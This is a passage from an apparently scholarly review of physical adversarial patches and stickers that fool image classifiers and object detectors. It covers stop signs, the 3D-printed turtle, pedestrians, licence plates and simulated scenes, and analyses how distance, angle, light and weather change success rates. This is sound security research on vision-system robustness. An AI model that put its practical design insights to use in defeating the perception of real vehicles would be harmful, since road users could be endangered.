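The logarithm also gives higher scores to patterns that work consistently across views. A pattern that gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in half of the views and 0.01 in the rest has an average log probability of about −2.3. One that gives it 0.6 in every view scores higher under EOT, at about −0.5. Making the classifier more certain in a view where the attack already works barely raises the average, so the large gains come from fixing views where it fails.

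The team tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target labels and ran Inception v3 on each one under 1,000 random transformations, including rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and scales from 0.9 to 1.4. On average, the classifier gave the target label under 96.4% of the transformations. In a simulation of 200 textured objects seen from any side, the average was 83.4%, but the rate was much lower for some objects.

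Finally, the researchers 3D-printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in 2. When it did not choose rifle, it often chose something similar, such as a revolver or a holster. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 31, and labelled it correctly in 10. It had correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects in all of a large number of photographs.

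These results indicate that the earlier perturbations were fragile because of how they were made. The 2016 experiment also used Inception v3, and perturbations designed for one view often failed there even though software had corrected the perspective. The turtle still fooled the classifier when the viewing angle changed, without any such correction.

But they don't settle the question of distance. In the set of views used for the printed objects, the farthest camera position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. In the July stop-sign test the ratio was three, and for a car that drives from 25 metres to 5 metres it is five. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) describes the early version of this work as showing objects misclassified from different angles "at a roughly fixed distance". Athalye and colleagues note that EOT offers no guarantee for views outside the chosen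 set.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) attacked road-sign classifiers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. Their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), also averages the attack's effect over many views, but takes them from real photographs of the target sign at different distances and angles. It confines the changes to the sign, or to sticker-shaped areas on it, and penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The team attacked two small classifiers, one that recognised 17 kinds of American sign and one trained mostly on German signs.

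In the lab test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The American classifier identified a full-size poster that looked like a faded stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 views. A set of black and white stickers also produced this result every time. Stickers shaped like graffiti succeeded in 10 views, including all seven from 15 feet or farther but only three of the eight from 10 feet or nearer.

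Against the other classifier, black and white stickers succeeded in 12 of the 15 views. From 10 feet, the attack worked head-on and at 30 degrees, but at 15 degrees the classifier recognised a stop sign with 75% confidence. An attack can therefore fail at some positions within the range of distances and angles where it generally works, and a test at only the limits of that range would miss those failures.

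For the drive-by test, the team filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 miles per hour. They kept every tenth frame from two consecutive videos. The classifiers labelled a clean sign correctly in every frame of the baseline test. Against the American classifier, the poster succeeded in all 37 frames and the stickers in 28 of 33 (84.8%). The stickers made for the other classifier succeeded in 28 of 32 (87.5%). The stickers failed only when the car was within about 5 feet of the sign, by which point the researchers argue it would be too late for the car to react.

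These rates are high, but they come from a handful of drives in uncontrolled lighting. The team had also adjusted the stickers by hand after noticing how the camera rendered them, and they credit those adjustments for some of the success. The rates are therefore for stickers tuned to one set-up, and a first attempt elsewhere might do worse.

### From classifiers to detectors

In both tests, the researchers cropped each image to the sign before giving it to the classifier. This cropping became the main point of contention in October, when *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai et al., 2017) tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates because its authors considered the result too clear to need a significance test.

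They argued that cropping tightly around the sign and resizing the crop to a standard shape removes most of the effect of distance and angle. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 30-inch stop sign is 500 pixels wide in the image at 5 feet and about 62 at 40 feet. The RP2 classifiers took images of 32 by 32 pixels, so after cropping and shrinking, both views would contain about the same amount of detail. Moving from 5 to 40 feet in the lab test therefore changed the classifiers' input much less than the range suggests. The drive-by videos were a harder test of distance, because the same sign would be only 10 pixels wide at 250 feet. The poster still succeeded in every sampled frame.

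The other arguments concerned how detectors differ from classifiers. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and rarely places it precisely, so an adversarial pattern must still work when the sign shifts within the box. A detector also processes the sign's surroundings, which cropping removes from a classifier's input. The RP2 classifiers took small images, which may have made them easier to fool because fewer pixels had to change.

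Lu and colleagues also found the claimed robustness puzzling in principle. If a pattern works across a range of distances and two viewing angles, the network's errors must extend continuously in three dimensions around it, and they saw no obvious reason why the errors would be arranged that way. They thought cropping was the simpler explanation. EOT and RP2 weaken this argument because they search for the unusual patterns that a network misclassifies across different views, so its errors need not extend this way around most patterns. The turtle shows that such unusual patterns exist for at least one classifier.

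The October test was a transfer attack, since Evtimov and colleagues had made the signs to fool their own small classifiers. It showed that fooling a cropped-sign classifier is no evidence of fooling a detector. It couldn't show that a pattern made to fool a detector would fail, and Lu and colleagues didn't claim that. They said only that nobody had yet produced such a pattern, and thought someone would more likely find one that works "just occasionally", from the right position.

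Replies followed within months. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) reports a small set of results in which stickers fooled YOLO and, to some extent, Faster R-CNN. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues gave a fuller answer in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), which adapts RP2 to the detector YOLO v2. YOLO v2 divides an image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. The adapted attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among these boxes. During optimisation, the researchers also varied the sign's size, position and perspective in the image, so they designed the pattern for the shifts that, according to the October paper, should disrupt it.

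Indoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 85.6% of video frames when Eykholt and colleagues used a poster and in 85% when they used stickers. Outdoors, the rates were 72.5% and 63.5%. Faster R-CNN, for which they hadn't designed the poster, missed the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. They ran all of these tests within 30 feet of the sign and left tests from moving vehicles to future work.

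The drive-by results of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, showed that Faster R-CNN could also fail throughout an approach when the attacker designed a sign to fool it. These perturbations were much more visible than the faint ones of 2016. Chen and colleagues call theirs overt and expect a person would probably notice them but still recognise a stop sign. They observe that graffiti, stickers or damage on ordinary signs can also confuse a detector. The successful replies therefore solved a somewhat easier problem than making an almost invisible change that still works as the camera moves.

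### Longer distances and wider angles

A car needs more than 30 feet to stop at many speeds, so researchers next tried to extend the attacks' range. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, tested hiding and appearing attacks at distances of up to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees, in sunny and cloudy weather. Their appearing attack combines two patterns in one poster, one designed to work from far away and the other from close up. This design accounts for the July finding that each pattern works best at a particular distance.

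On a cloudy day, the appearing attack succeeded in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, from every angle tested. In sunshine, its success dropped quickly beyond 15 metres. The hiding attack, by contrast, did better from far away. Averaged over the four angles, it succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but 70% at 10 to 15 metres. It also did better from the side, succeeding in 83% of frames at 60 degrees and 60% head-on.

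Zhao and colleagues also tested a clean sign, so attack gain can be estimated. YOLO v3 missed the clean sign in about 15% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and in less than 1% at 10 to 15 metres. If the light was comparable, the gain is about 74 points at the longer distance and 70 at the shorter, and most of the apparent advantage of distance disappears. More of the advantage of wide angles remains, with a gain of about 74 points at 60 degrees and 58 head-on. This supports the researchers' view that the detector's own weakness at wide angles doesn't explain most of the difference.

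Their other comparisons support the October argument about surroundings. The table shows the share of frames in which a hiding attack succeeded, with the camera facing the sign.

| Attack and detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, YOLO v3, sign on a pole | 92.4% | 53% |
| Zhao and colleagues, YOLO v3, no pole | 100% | 76.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Faster R-CNN, sign on a pole | 75.1% | 67% |
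| Zhao and colleagues, Faster R-CNN, no pole | 91.1% | 81% |

A stop sign was harder to hide from a detector both outdoors, where stop signs usually stand, and when mounted on its pole. Cropping removes the background and the pole, so experiments on cropped signs take away cues that help a detector resist the attack. Indoor tests of detectors also lack some of these cues, which may be one reason the poster by Eykholt and colleagues lost so much of its effect on Faster R-CNN outdoors.

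How much averaging over simulated views helps also depends on how closely those views resemble the ones the camera will have. When Zhao and colleagues optimised their hiding pattern with random backgrounds and transformations, it fooled YOLO v3 in 31% of frames between 5 and 25 metres. With realistic street backgrounds and matching sizes and angles, the rate rose to 53%. For Faster R-CNN, it rose from 43% to 67%.

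How well a pattern transferred to other detectors depended heavily on the model used to make it. Patterns made on Faster R-CNN to hide an object fooled other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while those made on YOLO v3 mostly succeeded in less than 20%.

In road tests filmed with a phone from a car moving at about 6 or 30 kilometres per hour, the success rates ranged from 60% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues also reported the best run of 100 consecutive frames, or 3.3 seconds, at distances beyond 10 metres. Outdoors against YOLO v3, all but one style of hiding pattern succeeded in about 93% or more of the frames in its best run, so the proposed majority vote would miss the sign if taken over those frames.

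But the camera in these recordings moved slowly. The recordings averaged roughly 900 frames for an approach from 25 metres to 1 metre, so at a steady pace 100 frames cover about 2.7 metres. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour covers that distance in about a third of a second, and a vote over a longer stretch might still be correct. Neither side had connected a detector to a car's controls, and nobody knew how a complete system would behave until researchers tried RP2 and similar patterns on commercial cars.

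## Controlled measurements of distance, angle and light

In a drive-by test, distance, angle and light all change at once, so the success rate can't show which of them weakened the patch. Several groups have instead kept the patch and scene the same and changed one condition at a time.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested the widest range of conditions. Its indoor scene contained a bottle, a cup, a plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. Its two patches, printed on ordinary paper, were a global patch meant to suppress detections from anywhere in the scene and a local patch that has to overlap the object it hides. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes photographs of people with 30 different printed patches in its benchmark of defences. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches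 Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) used a screen and six life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so that patches could be swapped without moving anything else. The table also includes the pedestrian study described earlier, which had 20 trials per combination.

| Study | Patches | Detector | Conditions | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schack and colleagues | 2, printed | YOLO v3 (global), YOLO v5 (local) | Rotation, size, brightness (4–61 lux), colour of light | Not given |
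| Zheng and colleagues | 30, printed | Not given | 3, 6 and 9 m; −90° to 90°; five light levels | 540 frames in all, or 18 per patch |
| Bagley and colleagues | Two new designs and an older one, on a screen | YOLO v2 | 2–9 m; 45° to either side; 20° up or down | Not given |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | Printed, 24 cm wide | Not given | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m; −30°, 0° and 30° | 20 |

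### Distance

Patches generally weaken as the camera moves away. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the detector's average precision for people rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres. An unpatched person doesn't normally become easier to detect from farther away, so the rise suggests that the patches lost much of their effect. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that printed patterns on traffic signs fooled the classifier in close to 80% of white-box trials. Their success also fell with distance but varied little with viewing angle.

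The pedestrian study found the opposite at very short range, where its patch worked better at 1 and 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres. The two results are compatible, because the pedestrian study's farthest camera position was only half as far away as the benchmark's nearest. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 24-centimetre patch is 480 pixels wide at 0.5 metres and 160 at 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the camera may capture only part of the person's body. Both results would be consistent with a patch that works best at a middle distance. But 20 trials per combination can reveal only large differences. A patch that succeeds in 16 of 20 trials at one distance and 19 of 20 at another may be equally effective at both.

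Bagley and colleagues tested distance in finer steps. They averaged the detector's highest score from each frame and compared the patches with a black screen and with random noise. Even without a patch, the cut-outs became harder to detect from farther away, and the patches' effect also tended to shrink with distance. The decline was very uneven, with large spikes at some distances. Bagley and colleagues suggest that ambient light and losses in the imaging process contribute.

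The cut-outs stayed rigid and the screen showed the same patch each time, so changes of posture and reprinting can't explain these spikes. One possible cause is the pattern's alignment with the camera's pixels, which a movement of a few millimetres can change. A screen's own pixel grid can also interfere with the camera's, so printed patches may behave less erratically. Testing at only three distances would miss such spikes, or could make one look like a trend.

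The new patches in this experiment consist of superpixels, which are irregular blocks of a single colour. Bagley and colleagues chose this structure because large blocks should remain distinct at distances where fine detail blends together. The new patches outperformed the older design at most distances. They also outperformed it on unprinted digital images, cutting the detector's average precision to 22% and 16%, compared with 25% for the older patch. Part of their physical advantage may therefore come from a stronger attack overall rather than better resistance to distance.

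### Size and placement

A larger patch is more effective, but it also covers more of the object. Schack and colleagues separated the two effects by also covering each object with random noise the same size as the patch. They counted a result for the local patch only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the patch. The table shows YOLO v5's average confidence in four of the objects. A dash means the patch hid too much of the object for a fair test.

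| Patch size | Person | Plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.704 | 0.814 | 0.670 | 0.915 |
| 4 × 4 cm | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.874 |
| 7 × 7 cm | 0.166 | 0.520 | 0.003 | 0.860 |
| 11 × 11 cm | 0 | 0.457 | 0 | 0.088 |
| 16 × 16 cm | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The effect of patch size is abrupt for some objects. A 7-centimetre patch barely affected the racket, while an 11-centimetre patch, with two and a half times the area, almost hid it from the detector. Schack and colleagues think the racket was hard to hide because the detector's training images include only about 5,000 rackets, compared with over 250,000 people. The detector was also most confident about the racket when there was no patch, so the racket may have been harder to hide because the patch had to lower that confidence further.

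Shrinking a patch reduces the share of the object it covers, whereas moving the camera back shrinks both in the image and leaves that share unchanged. These results therefore can't be used to predict how far away an 11-centimetre patch would work.

The global patch also became more effective as it grew from 12% to 30% of the image's width. It had to be fairly close to its target, and in digital tests it stopped affecting the racket when its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box.

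The best patch placement in a digital test may not be the best in practice. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used YOLO v3 to compare a patch on a car's roof with strips on the ground around the car. The strips worked best digitally, reducing the detector's objectness score (its confidence that a box contains an object) by an average of 85.51%. In real aerial images, the roof patch was more effective and more robust, which Woo and Lee attribute to its consistent visibility. Resolution may also have contributed, because the roof patch was 84 centimetres wide and each strip was only 20. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, the resolution in the decal study described earlier, a strip would be less than four pixels wide.

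### Angle

A flat patch looks narrower from the side, and in tests on people it also tends to work less well from there. In the benchmark, the detector's average precision was 30% to 50% lower within about 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles, even with defences in place. The pedestrian patch also worked best head-on and remained fairly effective at 30 degrees to either side. Bagley and colleagues found only roughly the steady loss of effect towards the sides that they had expected, and some patches still worked at the most extreme angles they tested.

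The stop-sign tests by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, gave the opposite result. Their hiding attack worked better at 60 degrees than head-on. This may be because a person remains easy to see when a patch on their chest is almost edge-on, whereas a flat sign narrows along with the pattern on it.

Schack and colleagues rotated the patch while the rest of the scene stayed still. The global patch kept its effect when they tilted it by up to 40 degrees about the horizontal or vertical axis. It lost its effect beyond 20 degrees about the third axis, by the usual convention the camera's line of sight, even though the patch's designers had included rotation in the optimisation. Rotation about the line of sight doesn't make the patch smaller, but it moves every part of the pattern to a new place. A 20-degree roll is unusual for a camera fixed to a car, so this limit matters more for drones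 and for patches on clothing.

The local patch withstood this kind of turn better and kept the bottle completely hidden at 60 degrees in both directions. However, a patch can work better when turned one way than the other. With the patch turned 60 degrees about the vertical axis, the detector's confidence in the cup was 0.14 on one side and 0.66 on the other. Testing only one side could therefore make the same patch seem either robust or nearly useless.

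Digital rotation reproduced the physical results for the global patch fairly well. The digital patch was stronger overall, but both versions lost their effect at about the same angles. Changing the size digitally also had a similar effect to changing it physically. The digital and physical results no longer matched when the researchers changed the light.

### Brightness

The studies conflict most clearly on brightness. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks weakened as the light increased across the five levels they tested. Schack and colleagues found the same for the global patch, but mostly the opposite for the local one.

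They fixed the camera's exposure to give a natural-looking image at a baseline brightness, then varied the room light from 4 to 61 lux. The global patch worked about as well in dimmer light as at the baseline. In brighter light, parts of the image saturated and the detector performed as well as it did without a patch. A digital patch kept its effect over the whole range. The table gives the detector's average confidence in four objects with the local patch in place.

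| Light | Person | Plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lux | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.367 | – |
| 6 lux | 0.541 | 0.498 | 0.258 | 0 |
| 15 lux | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0 | 0.377 |
| 35 lux | 0.043 | 0.528 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 61 lux | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.710 |

More light helped the local patch hide the person and the bottle, made little difference to the plant until the brightest settings, and made the racket easier to detect. Schack and colleagues suggest that the local patch saturated less because it had no bright spots of reflected light, but they say the differences need more testing.

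The racket's score of 0 at 6 lux may have little to do with the patch, because the detector may have had trouble detecting even an unpatched racket in a nearly dark room. The paper gives the confidence without a patch only for normal light. The rise from 0.377 to 0.700 in brighter light is better evidence that the patch weakened.

Even this rise is uncertain, because the racket results were hard to repeat. The paper has three tables with results for the same patch size in normal light, which seems to have been 15 lux. The person's confidence was similar each time, at 0.192, 0.166 and 0.162. The racket's was 0.134, 0.088 and 0.377, so repeating the set-up could change the result by almost 0.3.

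Differences in method could account for much of the conflict between the results for people. The benchmark used an iPhone, and phones normally adjust their exposure automatically. If this one did, extra light would have reduced noise in the image instead of saturating it, making people easier to detect with or without a patch. Average precision would then rise even if the patch worked as well as before. Comparing patched and unpatched people at each light level would show whether the light made the patch less effective.

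The choice of measure also matters. With a confidence threshold of 0.3, the person's average score is already too low for a detection at 15 lux, so the further drop to 0.009 changes little. In practice, the local patch improves mostly between 4 and 15 lux, which is very dim. Even 61 lux is well below typical office lighting of a few hundred lux, and daylight is far brighter. The saturation here came from the fixed exposure, so the results are weak evidence of how the patches would perform in sunshine.

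### Coloured light

Digital tests were least reliable at predicting the effect of coloured light. Schack and colleagues lit the scene with a lamp that could produce any hue on the colour wheel, where red is at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. The global patch failed under hues between about 200 and 300 degrees. YOLO v3 performed consistently under all hues without the patch, so the light must have weakened the patch's effect. When the researchers shifted the image's hue digitally, the patch lost only a little of its effect, between 150 and 200 degrees.

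In one matched pair of images, the detector's mean average precision with the patch was 40 out of 100 under the lamp and 14 after the digital adjustment. The 64% discrepancy in the paper's abstract is the relative difference between these two scores for a single scene. It doesn't mean that the attack succeeded 64% less often.

A digital hue shift moves every colour around the colour wheel by the same amount, so neighbouring blue and green stripes become two other contrasting colours, and white stays white. Under a red lamp, white paper looks red, but the blue and green stripes both look dark because they reflect little red light, so the contrast between them largely disappears.

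Schack and colleagues also trained a small neural network to find the digital adjustments that best matched the lamp's effect. The network had to change brightness, contrast and saturation as well as hue, and still couldn't reproduce the scene accurately. It was trained on only 23 images, so a better model might come closer. But an adjustment applied uniformly to the whole image can't reproduce light that falls more strongly on one side of a scene.

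The local patch was weakest in reddish light, at hues below about 30 degrees and above 300, and generally worked well from 40 to 200 degrees. This only partly matches the global patch's behaviour, although the paper calls the two very similar. At 248 degrees, where the global patch failed, the local patch reduced confidence in the plant to 0.37, the lowest value at any hue. Results for one patch under coloured light therefore do not reliably predict how a patch made for a different detector will perform.

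### Weather, motion and cameras

Controlled measurements in real weather are scarce. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches on pedestrians seen from above at 8 to 12 metres, in what appear to be simulated scenes. Of five weather conditions, foggy rain and clear nights gave the highest success rate, 79.17%. Both conditions make people harder to see, so the detector may have missed some of them even without a patch. Woo and Lee added simulated weather while optimising their aerial patches, but this didn't necessarily make the patches more effective and sometimes made them less effective.

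When Schack and colleagues blurred their images digitally, the patch affected the detector only if enough detail remained. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of overhead car detection, tested motion blur with three palm-sized toy cars because driving real cars fast in a small area would have been dangerous. The patch still worked on the moving cars. Detection confidence was 0.11 for an undefended model and 0.23 for one fine-tuned without the study's defence.

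This shows that an attack can work despite some motion blur, but how much depends on speed, exposure time and patch size. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 14 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. That is a sixth of the width of an 84-centimetre roof patch, but more than half the width of a 24-centimetre one. The results from toy cars can apply to real ones only if the blur covered a similar share of the patch.

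The studies provide even less evidence about cameras. Schack and colleagues repeated their brightness and hue tests with a second webcam, while the benchmark used a single phone. Cameras differ in how they process colour, contrast and noise before the detector receives an image. Woo and Lee cite earlier work in which differences between cameras strongly affected the stability of an attack.

*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that striped patches designed to fool systems that estimate depth from two cameras still worked when printed, but less well than in digital tests. The researchers attribute the drop to varying light and to taking the left and right photographs separately by hand. They also rotated patches in front of a commercial depth camera, which takes both images at once. The University of Florida's announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research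 finds* (2026) describes tests on several sensors. In one test, a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto a car made part of it seem closer than it was. The announcement gives no results by distance or light. The researchers will present the full study in November 2026.

### Combined conditions

Changing one condition at a time can't show how conditions interact. Suppose a patch lowers a detector's score by 10 points and needs to lower it by 6 to hide an object. If dim light removes 30% of the patch's effect and a side view removes 25%, the patch succeeds in either condition alone, with reductions of 7 and 7.5 points. With both at once, the reduction is only 5.25 points and the attack fails, even though the patch would have passed a separate test of each condition.

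In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) designed a printed border to make one licence-plate reader misread one car's plate. They photographed the plate from ten distances between 5 and 50 feet, at nine side-to-side positions and in four lighting conditions (full sun, dusk, and night with and without a camera flash), for a total of 360 combinations. They also took 358 control photographs without the border.

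The controls were essential because the plate reader often failed to find the plate even without an attack. Under the best conditions, the border reduced the share of correct readings by 60% and produced the attacker's chosen plate number 18% of the time. The grid covers many combinations but has only about one photograph for each, so a failure at any single position could be chance.

Testing every combination of distance, angle and light repeatedly requires many photographs. The benchmark's three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations, and dividing its angles into six ranges makes 90. At 20 photographs per combination, one patch would need 1,800 photographs and all 30 patches would need 54,000, a hundred times as many as the benchmark took. Those photographs would still cover only one phone and the few places the researchers had chosen.

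## Tests in simulated and reconstructed scenes

Researchers can add the patch to images by computer instead of taking tens of thousands of photographs. *PADetBench* (2024), a simulated benchmark, reports more than 8,000 evaluations of 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors, far more than any printed test described so far. Simulation lets researchers control viewing conditions, but the results depend on how closely the simulated patch resembles a printed one.

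Real photographs capture the effects of ink, lens and light, but the camera position can't be changed afterward. Researchers can change almost anything in a driving simulator, but the streets are artificial. The method that takes the least work is a flat overlay, in which software stretches an adversarial patch to fit the view and pastes it onto an image.

### Fixed sets of photographs

For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) collected 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Twenty volunteers each took three patches to at least five public places and photographed them with phones from various distances and angles. These were appearing attacks, each designed to make one of three detectors report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The researchers also pasted the patches digitally into other photographs. The table shows how often each detector reported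 the attacker's chosen object, and how often it reported any object at all, in response to the patches made for it.

| Detector | Chosen object, pasted | Chosen object, printed | Any object, pasted | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing seems to have reduced the success of targeted attacks by at least two thirds, but the printed patches also looked much smaller. They typically filled about 2% of the photograph, while the pasted ones filled 5% to 25%. Among patches that covered less than 10% of the image, Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object for 15% of the printed ones and only 7% of the pasted ones. Small patches of either kind rarely made the other two detectors report the chosen object. Size may therefore explain much of the apparent drop in targeted success.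 But even among small patches, pasted ones caused errors of any kind much more often than printed ones (80% compared with 41% for Faster R-CNN).

The rates for any object also lack a control. Detectors often labelled round patches as doughnuts or frisbees and square ones as televisions or books, but they might have done the same with any colourful print of that shape. The collection provides little evidence about steep angles, because labellers judged that only 15 photographs showed a patch from more than 45 degrees.

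The road-sign benchmark by Hingun and colleagues combines real photographs with digital patches. Software finds the corners of each sign to work out its perspective, then adjusts the patch's contrast and brightness to match the sign's. With a patch 10 inches square, the share of signs that three undefended detectors missed or mislabelled rose by 11 to 18 percentage points. For Faster R-CNN, it rose from 4.3% to 15.4%. With two patches of 10 by 20 inches, together about as large as those in the best-known stop-sign studies, the increase was 46 to 54 points.

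Simpler tests gave much higher success rates. On an artificial sign pasted onto random backgrounds, the small patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN 73% of the time, compared with 39% on a version of the benchmark that groups real signs by shape. The simpler test also did not predict which kinds of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting accounted for a large part of the difference in success rates. Leaving out the brightness and contrast adjustment raised the rate by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and by 23 for another detector, YOLOF.

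To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch. They compared the corner positions and pixel values of the real and rendered patches, which doesn't establish that a detector would make the same decision about both. They also assumed that every sign of a given type had the standard dimensions for American expressways. If a sign was smaller than that, the rendered patch covered less of it than a real 10-inch patch would, and the benchmark understates the attack's effect.

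### Driving simulators

Many simulator tests also use flat overlays. Researchers put a plain coloured placeholder on an object, find the placeholder's corners in each rendered frame, and paste the patch there. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALLUDE* that an error of a couple of pixels can make the patch look quite different from one frame to the next, and that the patch doesn't respond properly to the scene's light. They think such tests overestimate how strong attacks are.

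Researchers sometimes make simulations less realistic on purpose. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that daylight in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, bleached the colours of its patches. The team switched off lighting effects on the patches to concentrate on optimising them. The results therefore apply to patches whose colours stay much the same in sun and shade.

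Phute and colleagues instead apply the pattern to the object's surface inside the simulator, so that the scene's light falls on it. They drew 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and optimisation method from 5,400 possible ones, and optimised a new pattern for each. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced the detector's average precision below 50%. In 14 cases the detector missed the object even without an attack. The attack succeeded in 40 of the other 86, or 46.5%. It succeeded in all eight tests on traffic lights, three of ten on stop signs and none of ten on fire hydrants.

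The camera's path also affected the success rate, which was 78% for a fixed, raised camera but only 20% for one that flew past the object. Movement can't fully explain the difference, because the rate was lower for a fixed camera in front of the object (41%) than for either of two cameras that circled it (65% and 45%). Weather made no significant difference, but the researchers had optimised each pattern for the weather in which they tested it.

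A second experiment came closer to a physical attack because it kept each pattern fixed while the conditions changed. The researchers covered a simulated car with various patterns and ran the detector DETR on the images. The table gives DETR's average precision for the car, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. RAUCA is a previously published pattern, and the new pattern is the one Phute and colleagues made for DETR.

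| Condition | Clean car | Random pattern | RAUCA | New pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon, fixed camera | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Heavy rain, fixed camera | 100% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Night, fixed camera | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noon, camera flying past | 89% | 64% | 55% | 78% |
| Noon, camera circling nearby | 94% | 70% | 59% | 76% |
| Noon, camera circling farther away | 100% | 95% | 49% | 95% |

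Phute and colleagues report that their pattern hid the car completely in all nine weather and lighting conditions. At night, however, a random pattern did equally well, so the night results don't show that the optimisation helped. They also conclude that every pattern weakens when the camera moves. This understates the problem with their own pattern, which did no better than the random one on any of the three moving paths. RAUCA kept a clear advantage only on the wider circle.

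### Rebuilding a real scene

A simulated street usually corresponds to no real place, so its results may not apply to any particular junction. In AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang try to combine realism with control by rebuilding real scenes from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting. Software estimates the camera position for each photograph, then represents the scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs, called Gaussians, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. It adjusts the Gaussians until images rendered from the original camera positions match the photographs. It can then render the scene from new positions.

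Yuan and Zhang first optimise an ordinary two-dimensional patch for one image of the object, called the anchor view. By default, the patch covers 20% of the object. They then have to place it in the three-dimensional scene, but a single image doesn't determine its depth. A patch floating in front of a sign, for example, might look right only from the anchor view.

To prevent this, they recolour the Gaussians already on the object's surface without moving them, and add many new ones to reproduce the patch's fine detail. The new Gaussians start on a plane fitted to the surface and can't move far from it. The optimisation also penalises changes to the scene outside the patch, in the anchor view and several others. Without the added Gaussians, the average colour error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333, because the original ones couldn't reproduce the pattern's detail.

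With the patch in place, Yuan and Zhang define its operational envelope as

E = {θ ∈ Θ | S(θ) = 1}.

Here θ is one viewing condition, Θ is the set of conditions considered, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under θ and 0 if it fails. Each θ specifies the camera's orientation, its position relative to the object, and its zoom and framing. In practice, conditions are sampled and grouped into bins, and the success rate is reported for each bin. Two patches that each succeed in 30% of conditions can have very different envelopes, for instance if one works only within 5 metres and the other only beyond 20 metres.

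Light and weather aren't part of θ. An envelope measured this way therefore applies to the lighting at the time of the original photographs.

### Checking the reconstruction

Yuan and Zhang tested AdvScene on seven real scenes, three with a road sign as the target object and four with an everyday item such as a laptop or a book. For each scene, they made a targeted patch, printed it, attached it to the object and photographed it from many positions, taking an average of about 305 images per scene. They then rendered the reconstructed scene from the estimated camera position of each photograph. For comparison, they pasted a flat overlay of the same patch onto renderings of the clean scene. Every attack targeted a Vision Transformer classifier to which the attacker had full access. The table shows the success rates.

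| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
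| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The flat overlay predicted the printed patch's performance poorly in close views from the side, where the overlay succeeded 59.85% of the time and the printed patch almost never did. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the overlay keeping an appearance that a real patch loses when seen at an angle. AdvScene reproduced the printed patch's result in these views almost exactly.

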